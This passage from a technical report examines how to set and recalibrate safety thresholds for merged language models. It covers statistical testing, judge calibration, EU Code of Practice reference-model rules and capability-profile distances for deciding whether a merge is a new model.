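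The weighted average is harder to manipulate. With C at 1%, the pass mark rises only from 9% to about 9.5%. Raising C's share to 10% would raise the mark to 14.3%, but would normally also make the merge less safe. The developer benefits only if the merge is safer than the average of its parents, as the Llama merges by Hammoud and colleagues were. The looser mark then lets the developer put less effort into safety elsewhere.

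The weighted-average rule also gives the developer little reason to make a merge safer. Reducing B's share from 50% to 30% would lower the parents' average from 7% to 5%. The pass mark would also fall, from 9% to 7%, so the developer would be no closer to passing.

The safest-parent rule discourages developers from using unusually safe parent models. Under the base-fallback rule, a developer gains by choosing a weak base model and a short list of tests. The fixed limit is the hardest to exploit, but a company that has merged models in several rounds may still have some choice about which earlier model's limit applies.

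A fixed ceiling on a relative limit removes most of the advantage of using unsafe parent models, provided the ceiling is based on a judgement about harm. In the example, the pass mark could then never rise above 5%, however unsafe parent C was. The developer can still calculate the weighted average to check whether merging did any damage, without using it to decide whether to release the model.

### Classifying a merge by its most capable parent

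A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, so its level has no reason to change with the parents. The developer does need to know which safeguards to use before anyone has tested the merge. One cautious rule, again a construction and not a published standard, is:

provisional classification = highest classification of any parent

If one parent needs strong safeguards because of its knowledge of biology and the other does not, the merged model gets them until its own test results justify weaker ones. This rule stops a developer from arguing that a merge with a 20% share of a dangerous model has only 20% of that model's dangerous ability. Merges often keep most of what their parents could do, and abilities don't shrink in proportion to a parent's share.

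The rule fails when a merge is more capable than all of its parents, as the Gemma merges were on WMDP. It should therefore set only a minimum level of safeguards, and a merge with a low provisional classification should still be tested.

A developer could make the rule more cautious by treating a parent that scores just below a threshold as having crossed it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the merges exceeded their higher-scoring parent on WMDP by at most 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen, so a buffer of 3 points would have covered both. But the evidence for that figure is thin, as it comes from two pairs of models and one multiple-choice test. A merge that combines two separate skills, like the model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, might exceed its parents by far more.

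Lowering a classification should take more evidence than raising it. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only show that the testers failed to bring it out. Anyone who wants to classify a merge below its most capable parent should therefore show that they tried seriously to elicit the ability.

This rule creates better incentives than the relative behaviour limits do. A developer who believes a merge is harmless has a good reason to test it, and one who leaves out the most dangerous parent to get a lower classification has probably made a less dangerous model. The main loophole is a parent that nobody has assessed, which is common among models downloaded from public sites. If unassessed parents counted as harmless, developers would benefit from knowing less about the parents they use. The rule works only if an unassessed parent is treated as being in the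 highest class it could plausibly reach until someone has tested either it or the merge.

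## Recalibrating a threshold with new measurements

A pass mark calculated from the parents' scores is only an estimate of what to expect from a model nobody has tested. Recalibration replaces it with a pass mark set from new measurements on the merged model itself. The procedure below is a construction, not a published standard, and borrows from psychometrics (the science of mental tests), medical statistics and AI testing:

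1. Restate the limit in terms of harm.
2. Elicit the merged model's behaviour afresh.
3. Test the merged model, the base model and every parent under identical conditions.
4. Check that the score still tracks the harm.
5. Set the pass mark, with a margin for error.
6. Confirm the result on data that nobody has used before.

The limit comes first so that the merge's score can't influence it.

### Restating the limit and repeating the tests

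In the invented example, the developer based the 5% limit on the base model's score. To restate the limit, the developer has to say what it protects people from. For example, the limit might mean that no more than one in twenty requests for help with fraud should get an answer a criminal could use. If the developer can't say this, they can recalibrate the limit only as a tolerance.

A merged model may need different test settings from its base. Its parents may have learned different formats for marking where a user's message ends and the reply begins, and the merge may refuse reliably in one format but not the other. Testers should try every format that users are likely to use and repeat any adaptive attack from the start.

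Language models choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same request. A single response matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and using three responses raised this to 95%, so the paper recommends at least three per request. For the most dangerous requests, a majority verdict may be too lenient because a user can ask again. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of success.

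The base model and the parents need retesting because their old scores may come from different software. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same model output after changing only the filter that extracts the final answer, and the score on school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A developer who compared a new score for the merge with an old one for the base could mistake a change like this for an effect of merging. If the parents' scores have also changed on retesting, the test itself is probably different.

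### Checking the judge

An unsafe-response rate of 6% usually means an automatic judge labelled 6% of the answers unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs got worse on other models, and that many did little better than random guessing on some models. A judge that worked well on the base model may therefore work badly on the merge.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident in a group of verdicts but only 70% of them are right, the gap is 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap over all verdicts. For Llama-Guard, a widely used classifier, the error ranged from 10.5% on answers written by Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers written by Solar. These models are old,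 and the range for Llama-Guard 3 was narrower, but its error was still between 17.1% and 36.5%.

Writing style may be one cause. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a change of style alone made Llama-Guard raise more false alarms, even though human annotators found the content no more harmful. Merging a terse chat model with a verbose specialist model could easily cause such a change.

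The developer can check whether the judge makes different errors on the merged and base models by having people label a random sample of each model's answers, including some that the judge passed. If the errors differ, the developer can't compare the two models' scores without correcting them.

### Equal ability and equal chances

Even with a perfect judge, a 5% rate might not mean the same thing in two models. Psychometricians require a test to have measurement invariance before they use it to compare groups. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, quotes the formal definition, which requires that the distribution of scores among test-takers with the same level of a trait not depend on their group.

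Item response theory gives those chances a formula. In a common version, a test-taker passes an item with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a safety test, each item is a harmful request, passing means refusing it, and θ is the model's general tendency to refuse. A model whose θ equals an item's b refuses that request half the time.

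Suppose the base model and the merge both have θ = 2, and a is 1 for both requests in this table:

| Request | Difficulty for the base | Base refuses | Difficulty for the merge | Merge refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 0 | 88% | 0 | 88% |
| Help with a toxic chemical | 0 | 88% | 1.5 | 62% |

The models have the same general tendency to refuse, but the merge is much more likely to answer the chemistry request. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. If the merge were instead weaker in general, with a lower θ of 1, it would refuse each request 73% of the time. A total score can hide the problem if the merge also refuses more requests of some milder kind, which would offset its chemistry answers.

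In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to results from 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They sorted OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then compared the two companies' models within each band. They set the threshold for counting a difference by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no real difference between the companies. Thirteen requests functioned differently for the two companies' models. When they separately scored direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one still did. They caution that the narrower scores could have hidden real differences between the companies.

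A single tendency to refuse also explained the results poorly. Copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on whether the model has memorised it. A merged model that could no longer reproduce some passages from books would score as safer without being any more likely to refuse. Developers therefore have good reason to report results for each kind of request separately, and perhaps to set separate limits.

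This method is hard to apply to a single merge because it compares groups. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models from each developer. Making 20 merges of the same parents wouldn't properly solve the problem, since many of them would be near-copies. A simpler substitute is to compare the merge with its base on each kind of request, using enough requests of each kind. Total scores can hide differences between models. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), two 70-billion-parameter models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one did better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

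### When the test has changed

Test equating corrects for a change in the test, not in the test-taker. A developer would need it after replacing the attack prompts with new ones written for the merged model. If the old prompts succeed against the base model 3% of the time and the new ones 6%, the new test is harder, and a 5% limit is stricter on it than on the old one.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes keeping some questions, called anchor items, in both versions of a test. Holding their estimated difficulty constant puts both sets of scores on the same scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) instead has the same models answer every part of a benchmark, so their results show how the parts compare.

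A developer could link the old and new prompts by testing the base model and the parents on both, but there are usually too few of these models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) estimates that detecting a 10% departure in the link between two benchmark versions would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both, even under favourable assumptions. A developer with a base and two parents would do better to keep the old prompts and report results on the new ones separately.

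Equating also relies on the anchor items working the same way for every test-taker. It can't correct the chemistry problem in the table above, where both models take the same test and only the merge's response differs.

### Resetting a classifier's cut-off

Many judges score each answer and flag it as unsafe if the score is above a cut-off. If a merged model's harmless answers tend to score higher than the base model's did, the old cut-off will produce more false alarms. The developer can choose a new cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate the same.

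This requires a set of the merge's own answers that people have confirmed to be harmless. The classifier scores them, and the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated inputs, gives the rule:

position of the cut-off = (number of harmless answers + 1) × (1 − false-alarm rate), rounded up

With 999 harmless answers and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the cut-off is the 990th-lowest score, which leaves nine answers above it. This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% on average, provided later harmless answers resemble those in the set. According to the paper, changing the classifier or the population of inputs requires new harmless data.

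An old cut-off can raise many more false alarms when the inputs change. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set cut-offs for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), cut-offs raised no false alarms on 192 replies from each of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, they wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. These experiments changed the inputs and didn't involve merging, but they give little reason to expect an old cut-off to still work after the model changes.

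Resetting the cut-off can greatly reduce false alarms. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports false-alarm rates as high as 79% when the target was 5%, and resetting the cut-off on the new harmless data met the target every time. However, the researchers set and checked the new cut-offs on the same data, so the result doesn't show how well those cut-offs would work on further data.

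The number of harmless answers also matters. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) bounds how far the true false-alarm rate can exceed its target. With 95% confidence, the excess is at most 9.6 percentage points for 200 answers and 3 for 2,000. The typical error is much smaller, but a developer who wants a firm guarantee needs a lot of data.

The same paper points out that controlling false alarms doesn't limit how many unsafe answers the classifier misses. This can make an unchanged model look safer. Suppose 6% of a merge's answers to harmful requests are truly unsafe:

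| | False-alarm rate | Unsafe answers caught | Measured unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cut-off | 4% | 90% | 9.2% |
| Reset cut-off | 1% | 60% | 4.5% |

Resetting the cut-off brings the merge under the 5% limit without any change in its behaviour. A developer who knows how many unsafe answers the classifier catches can correct for this:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false-alarm rate)

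For the reset cut-off, this gives (4.5 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1), or about 6%. To estimate the share caught, people have to find and label some of the merge's unsafe answers. A fairly safe merge produces few of these, and with only 30, the 60% estimate could be off by almost 18 percentage points either way.

### How many prompts a pass mark needs

If the limit is a true rate of 5%, the pass mark has to be below 5%, because a model slightly over the limit can score under 5% by luck. The next table lists pass marks that give a model exactly at the limit at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

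| Harmful requests | Most unsafe answers allowed | Pass mark | True rate at which a model passes four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 1,470 | 59 | 4.0% | 3.6% |

With 128 requests, even the base model, at 3%, would pass only about a quarter of the time. A small test is therefore mostly a problem for developers of safe models, as long as nobody treats an inconclusive result as a pass. These figures account only for sampling error, so doubts about the judge are a reason to set the pass mark even lower.

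Showing that a merge is no more than 2 points worse than its base takes a large test of both models. Singh gives a formula for comparing compressed models with their originals, and it works equally well here:

prompts per model = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ tolerance²

Here p is the unsafe-response rate of both models. The value 1.645 allows a 5% chance of accepting a merge that is truly 2 percentage points worse, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting one that is as safe as the base. With p at 5% and a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,470 prompts per model. If the merge is 1 point worse, which the tolerance permits, keeping the 80% chance of accepting it requires about 6,400 prompts per model.

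Public safety tests are often small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a published claim that one model was better than another at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The two public tests, with 313 and 250 prompts, were too small to support the claim without the developer's larger internal tests.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. That number then depends on how often the models get different verdicts, so the disagreement rate replaces 2 × p × (1 − p) in the formula. If the merge and the base disagree on 4% of prompts, about 620 prompts are enough. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that pairing typically cut the number of prompts needed to about a quarter. A merge probably differs from its base more than a compressed copy does, so the reduction is likely to be smaller.

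A test needs more prompts if some of them are rewordings of the same request. Wording 294 requests in five ways each gives 1,470 prompts, but these contain less information than 1,470 separate requests. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops sample-size formulas for this kind of clustered data. If the results for different wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction triples the number of prompts needed.

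The developer should also state the tolerance before testing, which seems to be rare. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

### Confirming the result on unseen data

Developers often try many merge weights and keep the merge with the best score. If 20 independent candidates each have a true unsafe-response rate of 6% and are each tested on 128 requests, the best-scoring one will give about three unsafe answers on average, an apparent rate of about 2.5%. Each candidate has about a 1.5% chance of meeting the pass mark of at most two unsafe answers, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will meet it is about 27%.

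This effect is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best version. When all the candidates are equally good, their formula reduces to:

average overstatement = expected best of K random draws × noise specific to each candidate

The expected best of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87. In the example, the noise is 2.1 points, so the overstatement is about 1.87 × 2.1, or 3.9 points. The exact figure is nearer 3.5, because the normal distribution is only an approximation when there are so few unsafe answers.

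Merges of the same parents tend to make the same mistakes, and an error that all the candidates share doesn't affect which one wins. If half of the variance is shared, the noise specific to each merge falls to about 1.5 points and the overstatement to about 2.8. If all 20 merges gave identical answers, there would be no overstatement.

More test items also reduce the effect. When Hu and Tang used only 16 items for selection, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

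The remedy is to choose a merge first and then test it on requests that were not used to choose it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise recommends freezing the choice of checkpoint before an independent evaluation. The final test still has to be large. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 new items removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points.

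A final set of requests also becomes a less reliable test when the developer reuses it. If a merge fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same requests, those requests are now being used to select a merge as well as to test it. The developer needs a new set for each attempt, or a stricter pass mark that accounts for all the attempts.

### Tolerances and small tests in ReSI

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe software that attacks a model, trains candidate replacements on the successful attacks, and accepts one only if it passes several checks. It involves no merging, but a developer could use the same kind of checks to choose among merges:

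| Measure | Prompts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 128 | Fewer than the current model |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 50 | At most 3 points below the original model |
| Instructions followed | 50 | At most 3 points below the original model |

If the model's unsafe-response rate is already below 5%, the software checks for improvement on 50 harder requests instead. The rate on the 128 ordinary requests may then rise by up to 2 percentage points.

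The 3-point tolerances are always relative to the original model, so small losses can't build up from round to round. The 2-point tolerance is relative to the current model, which changes after each accepted round, so the rate could in principle rise by 6 points over the maximum of three rounds without breaking the rule.

These tests are too small to check such tolerances reliably. With 50 harmless requests, each refusal counts for 2 percentage points, so a model can refuse at most one more request than the original. If the original answered 48 of the 50, a new model with the same true answer rate of 96% would fail about 14% of the time on a fresh sample of 50, and one with a true rate of only 90% would pass about a quarter of the time.

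Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 harder requests and both 50-prompt checks overlapped with their final tests, so those results are not independent evidence. They also say that their single-run comparisons don't establish statistical significance. The 2,000 ordinary harmful requests in the final test had no such overlap, and on these the rate for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, fell from 11.05% to 0.45%. Selection effects couldn't plausibly explain that drop. On another attack, which the software had not used for training or selection, the average success rate across four models fell from 86% to 31%.

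The evidence that the models stayed helpful is weaker. Two of the four lost 2.8 points, or seven of 250 requests, on the final test of harmless requests, just inside the 3-point tolerance. That test also overlapped with the one used to select the models.

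## Relying on the assessment of an earlier model

Fully testing a merged model and all its parents is expensive, so a developer who has already assessed one of the parents, or an earlier product, will want to reuse that work. The EU's Code of Practice has rules for this, although they were not written with merging in mind.

Independent experts prepared the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The chapter therefore does not cover most merges on public sites, but it would cover a merge of leading models by one of these companies.

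The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a two-part test. A company shows that some earlier model is a "safe reference model", then that its new model is "similarly safe or safer". The test doesn't mention merging, so its application to merges below is this report's interpretation, not official guidance.

### Which models can serve as a reference

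A model can be a safe reference model for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

1. **History.** The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
2. **Visibility.** The company relying on it knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
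3. **No other warning signs.** Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The history condition is easier for older models to meet. A model released in June 2025 meets it even if no one ever assessed its risks, while one released that August needs the full assessment. This spares companies from having to go back and assess their old products, but a "safe reference model" may be safe only in the sense that nothing has visibly gone wrong.

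The Code assumes that a company has visibility into any model it developed, so a company that merges its own models meets that condition. The history condition may be harder to meet. Cohere trained specialist models in order to merge them, and such a specialist may never be put on the market or assessed on its own. The company would then have to use an earlier finished product as the reference. The Code allows this, since it doesn't require the reference to be a parent or other relative of the new model.

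If the reference is another company's model, the Code assumes visibility only when the company relying on it has everything it would need to do the full risk assessment itself, including the weights. A downloaded model comes with weights, but often without a description of the training data or the safeguards. The company could still argue that it knows enough, but it would have to allow a wider safety margin for whatever it doesn't know. This would be hard to argue for a downloaded model that is itself a merge of unnamed parents.

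A third party's model can also be a parent without being the reference. Suppose a company merges its own assessed chat model with a downloaded chemistry model and uses the chat model as the reference. All three conditions may hold, because they concern only the chat model. The chemistry model matters when the company compares the merged model with the reference.

### When a merge is similarly safe

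The new model has to meet three conditions as well, again separately for each systemic risk:

1. **Scenarios.** The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, give or take a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
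3. **Characteristics.** No known difference between the models could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A merge can fail the scenario condition by combining abilities. The Code lists long-horizon planning and weapons-related knowledge as separate sources of risk, so a merge could create a new scenario if the reference model has the knowledge and another parent has the planning ability. The company should foresee this, since it presumably merged the models to combine their abilities.

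The benchmark condition is stricter for merges than it looks. In this invented example, two tests measure skills useful for cyberattacks:

| Model | Finding software flaws | Writing attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 60% | 40% |
| Parent B | 40% | 60% |
| Merge | 50% | 50% |

The merge doesn't beat the better parent on either test, but it fails the condition against both parents because it scores 10 points higher than each one on the test where that parent is weaker. The company can't combine the parents' best scores into one reference, because under the Code's glossary comparisons refer to a single version of a model. As far as the text shows, it could use a different reference model for each risk, but for cyberattacks it would need one model that scores at least 50% on both tests, perhaps an older and larger product.

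A merge made to raise benchmark scores doesn't automatically fail, because the only benchmarks that count are those relevant to the risk. Better coding would probably matter for cyberattacks, for example, but better poetry wouldn't. Hazardous knowledge can still rise along with general performance, as it did in the Gemma merges that scored up to 2.4 points above their higher-scoring parent on WMDP. Whether 2.4 points is "minor" depends on what the extra knowledge would let someone do, and the Code gives no number. A company that advertises its merge as a clear improvement would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that the increase is immaterial.

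Lightweight benchmarks also tend to test skills one at a time, so they could miss a dangerous combination. The Code partly guards against this by requiring companies to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations.

The benchmark condition treats a higher score as more dangerous, which makes sense for hazardous abilities but not for refusals. A loss of refusals would count under the characteristics condition, which covers tendencies and safeguards. Having no test results is a poor reason for a company to claim that there is no "known" difference, because enough published merges have lost refusals that the company can foresee the problem before testing.

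Samwald and colleagues suggest reviewing training data for signs of tampering, but the company can't do this for the downloaded chemistry model if its developer hasn't published the data. Changing the method of release can also matter. If the company offered the reference model only through its own servers but releases the merge for download, outsiders can remove the merge's safeguards, even if the two models behave identically at release.

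Companies must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information when they judge visibility, benchmarks and characteristics. This is in tension with the allowance for a "negligible margin of error" on benchmarks. If the reference scores 50% and the merge scores 51%, the merge could pass under the allowance but fail under a wide margin, because its true score might be 54%. On a cautious reading, a merge should score clearly below its reference or come with strong evidence that a small increase is harmless.

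### What the company gains

A company whose merge qualifies as similarly safe or safer gets four exemptions:

| Normal duty | Exemption for a similarly safe model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access to the model after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on its most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
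| Publish a summary of the report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

Even if a parent model passed its assessment, the company must still identify the merged model's risks, evaluate the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a report. In the report, the company must justify both its choice of reference model and its claim that the merged model is similarly safe.

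The exemption mainly lets the company avoid scrutiny by outsiders, which seems questionable for a merge. A team that has combined several models has its own expectations about the result, and outside evaluators are more likely to try something the team didn't think of. The exemption is easier to defend for a model such as an average of the last few checkpoints of one training run.

The Code also allows a more modest form of reuse that doesn't depend on a reference model. Companies needn't repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. After merging two models, for instance, a company could still use a study of how attackers obtain dangerous chemicals, but not an old measurement of how often one of the parent models refuses to help those attackers.

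A reference model can lose its status, perhaps because researchers discover that it gives far more help with cyberattacks than anyone had realised. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it had skipped. If it has released five merges that rely on the same parent, it has to do this for each one.

Six months is a long time to leave a possibly dangerous model on the market, but the company still has other duties during that period. If the discovery seriously undermines the case that the merged model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its report within a reasonable time. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

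The Code leaves it unclear whether a similarly safe model can become a reference. It can if it has completed the full risk assessment, but parts of that assessment may have been reduced because the model was similarly safe. If each merged model could serve as the reference for the next, "minor" increases could add up over several rounds of merging unless the company always used the original model as the reference. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce could settle this question.

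### Measuring how far a merge has moved

Companies also need to know whether a changed model is legally still the same model, because the AI Act places duties on the provider of each general-purpose model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this question for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed, as one consideration among several. Their study is external and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

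Their preferred measure compares capability profiles, which are short lists of numbers describing what a model can do. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre chooses four broad abilities:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Testers rate thousands of questions by how much of each ability they demand. A model's level in an ability is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, excluding questions that demand more of another ability. A model at 3.0 in reasoning gets about half of the level-3 reasoning questions right.

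Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two ways to measure the distance between an original profile and an altered one:

L1 distance = sum of the differences in all abilities, ignoring their signs

L∞ distance = largest single difference, ignoring its sign

Take an invented merge of two parents:

| Model | Attention | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
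| Parent 2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Merge | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The merge differs from parent 1 by 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, so the L1 distance is 1.6 and the L∞ distance is 0.8. It differs from parent 2 by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the L1 distance is 0.6 and the L∞ distance is 0.2.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it takes every ability into account and because successive changes add up. Suppose one update raises a model's reasoning by 0.4 and a later one raises its comprehension by 0.4. The L1 distance from the original grows from 0.4 to 0.8, while the L∞ distance stays at 0.4. A developer could therefore change one ability after another without exceeding an L∞ limit. The L1 distance doesn't always grow, though, since a later change can reverse an earlier one.

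They regard the cut-off as a policy choice, so they don't propose one. They add that whoever chooses it may need data on how many altered models would count as new at each possible value, which they didn't have.

If a regulator set the cut-off at an L1 distance of 1.0, the merge in the example would be a new model relative to parent 1 but not relative to parent 2. The study assumes a single original model, so it doesn't resolve this. One sensible solution, which is not from the study, is to measure the distance from the model whose assessment the developer wants to reuse. The developer could then try to rely on parent 2's assessment but not on parent 1's.

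The parents are 2.2 apart, which is the sum of their distances from the merge (1.6 and 0.6). The distances add up like this whenever the merge lies between its parents in every ability. Two parents more than 2.0 apart therefore can't both be within 1.0 of their merge. If the two distances add up to more than the distance between the parents, the merge is outside the parents' range in at least one ability, which is a warning that it may have become better than both at something.

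The choice of merge weights can also decide whether a merge counts as new. A merge halfway between these parents would be 1.1 from each, so it would count as new relative to both. The developer could avoid that label by giving parent 2 a larger share, which would bring the merge within 1.0 of it.

A merge can be close to a parent without being similarly safe, because distance measures the size of a difference but not its direction. A merge that gains 0.2 in an ability is as far from its parent as one that loses 0.2. The merge in the example is close to parent 2 but better at comprehension. If comprehension mattered for a systemic risk, the merge could still fail the Code's benchmark condition.

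A more serious limitation is that none of the four abilities is a hazardous skill or a tendency to refuse. Merging with an uncensored model could leave the profile almost unchanged while making the model answer nearly anything. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies but leave that to future work. Until someone develops one, a small profile distance is weak evidence that a behaviour limit still fits the merged model.

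### Measuring whether the answers agree

Two models can have the same profile and still get different questions right. The study therefore also considers CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement), a measure from another research group that compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate the observed agreement, a tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, adds up the products for each question and averages the totals over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

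expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. CAPA is 1 if the models always choose the same answer with full confidence, 0 if they agree only as often as unrelated models would, and negative if they agree less than that.

Suppose a parent and a merge each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same answer 85% of the time. If each chosen answer is simply given a probability of 1, unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 65%, of the questions. CAPA is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The models are equally accurate, but their agreement is much weaker after accounting for the agreement expected between unrelated models.

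With some adaptation, CAPA's formula could also compare refusals. Each harmful request would be a question with two options, refusing and complying, and refusing would count as correct. If the base model complies with 3% of requests, the merge complies with 6% and they make the same choice 95% of the time, CAPA is only about 0.42, because most of that agreement is expected when both models refuse nearly everything. Of every 100 requests, the merge complies with four that the base refused and refuses one that the base answered. This use of CAPA is constructed for this report, and anyone applying it would still need to read those four answers to see how dangerous they are.

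Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles over CAPA for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because CAPA depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. A narrow set of questions wouldn't represent the model's overall behaviour, and a set broad enough to do so would be impractical. But being able to choose the questions helps a developer who has one specific worry. Running CAPA on biology questions, for example, could reveal a change that a broad profile would miss, although it wouldn't show whether the merged model had become better or worse.

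### Merging is missing from the list of alterations

Because measuring behaviour takes effort, the study also looks for quicker signs that a model has changed substantially. The modifications it lists are fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another), unlearning (removing particular knowledge), pruning (deleting parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). Possible signs of the size of a change include its cost, the compute and data used, and how far the weights moved. The study doesn't list merging, but it notes that its list isn't exhaustive.

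Merging would be hard to place among the listed alterations. Most merges use very little compute and no new data, so they look trivial on those measures. But a merge usually changes nearly every weight, which makes it look like a complete replacement. Quantisation has the most similar pattern, but according to the study it should make a model worse, whereas merging can make a model better.

According to the study, adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so effort can be a reasonable sign of new ability. Merging is an exception because other people have already done the work. Someone who merges in a specialist chemistry model may get the benefit of months of training in a few minutes.

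Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing which signs are reliable. Researchers would apply an alteration at varying strengths to several models and measure how much their capability profiles change. If a sign predicts the change well, they would set a limit on it. For merging, they could vary the merge weights, the method, the number of parents and the distance between the parents. A limit that works for one family of models might not work for another, since in the earlier results the same kind of merge made some base models safer and others less safe.

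### Testing the original and the modified model together

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by legal scholar Hacker and operations management professor Holweg, proposes dividing testing between the original model's developer and the company that modifies it. The developer would run general benchmarks, and the second company would test the modified model in the setting where people will use it. The companies would also run the same tests on both models and compare the results.

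One purpose is to find out who is responsible for a fault. In one example, a company adapts a general model into a chatbot that assesses customers for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates. The original model's developer is responsible if that model discriminates in the same way, and otherwise the company is.

A merge has at least two parent models, possibly from different developers, so the company that made the merge would need to test every parent. If one parent discriminates and the merge does too, that parent is the likely source. If the merge discriminates but no parent does, the merging itself is probably the cause. When both parents discriminate slightly and the merge does so more strongly, the comparison doesn't clearly identify the cause. The company could then remake the merge several times, leaving out a different parent each time, and repeat the test. This is practical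 because merging takes little compute.

Hacker and Holweg also want a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified copies of their models, so that others can make these comparisons later. They consider the storage manageable, at gigabytes or terabytes per model. If a developer had not deposited a copy, the law would presume that the original model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. Hacker and Holweg accept that this would need new legislation. They also suggest a register for modified models. For merges, each entry would be most useful if it named the exact version of every parent model and the merge recipe, because nobody can repeat the comparison without them.

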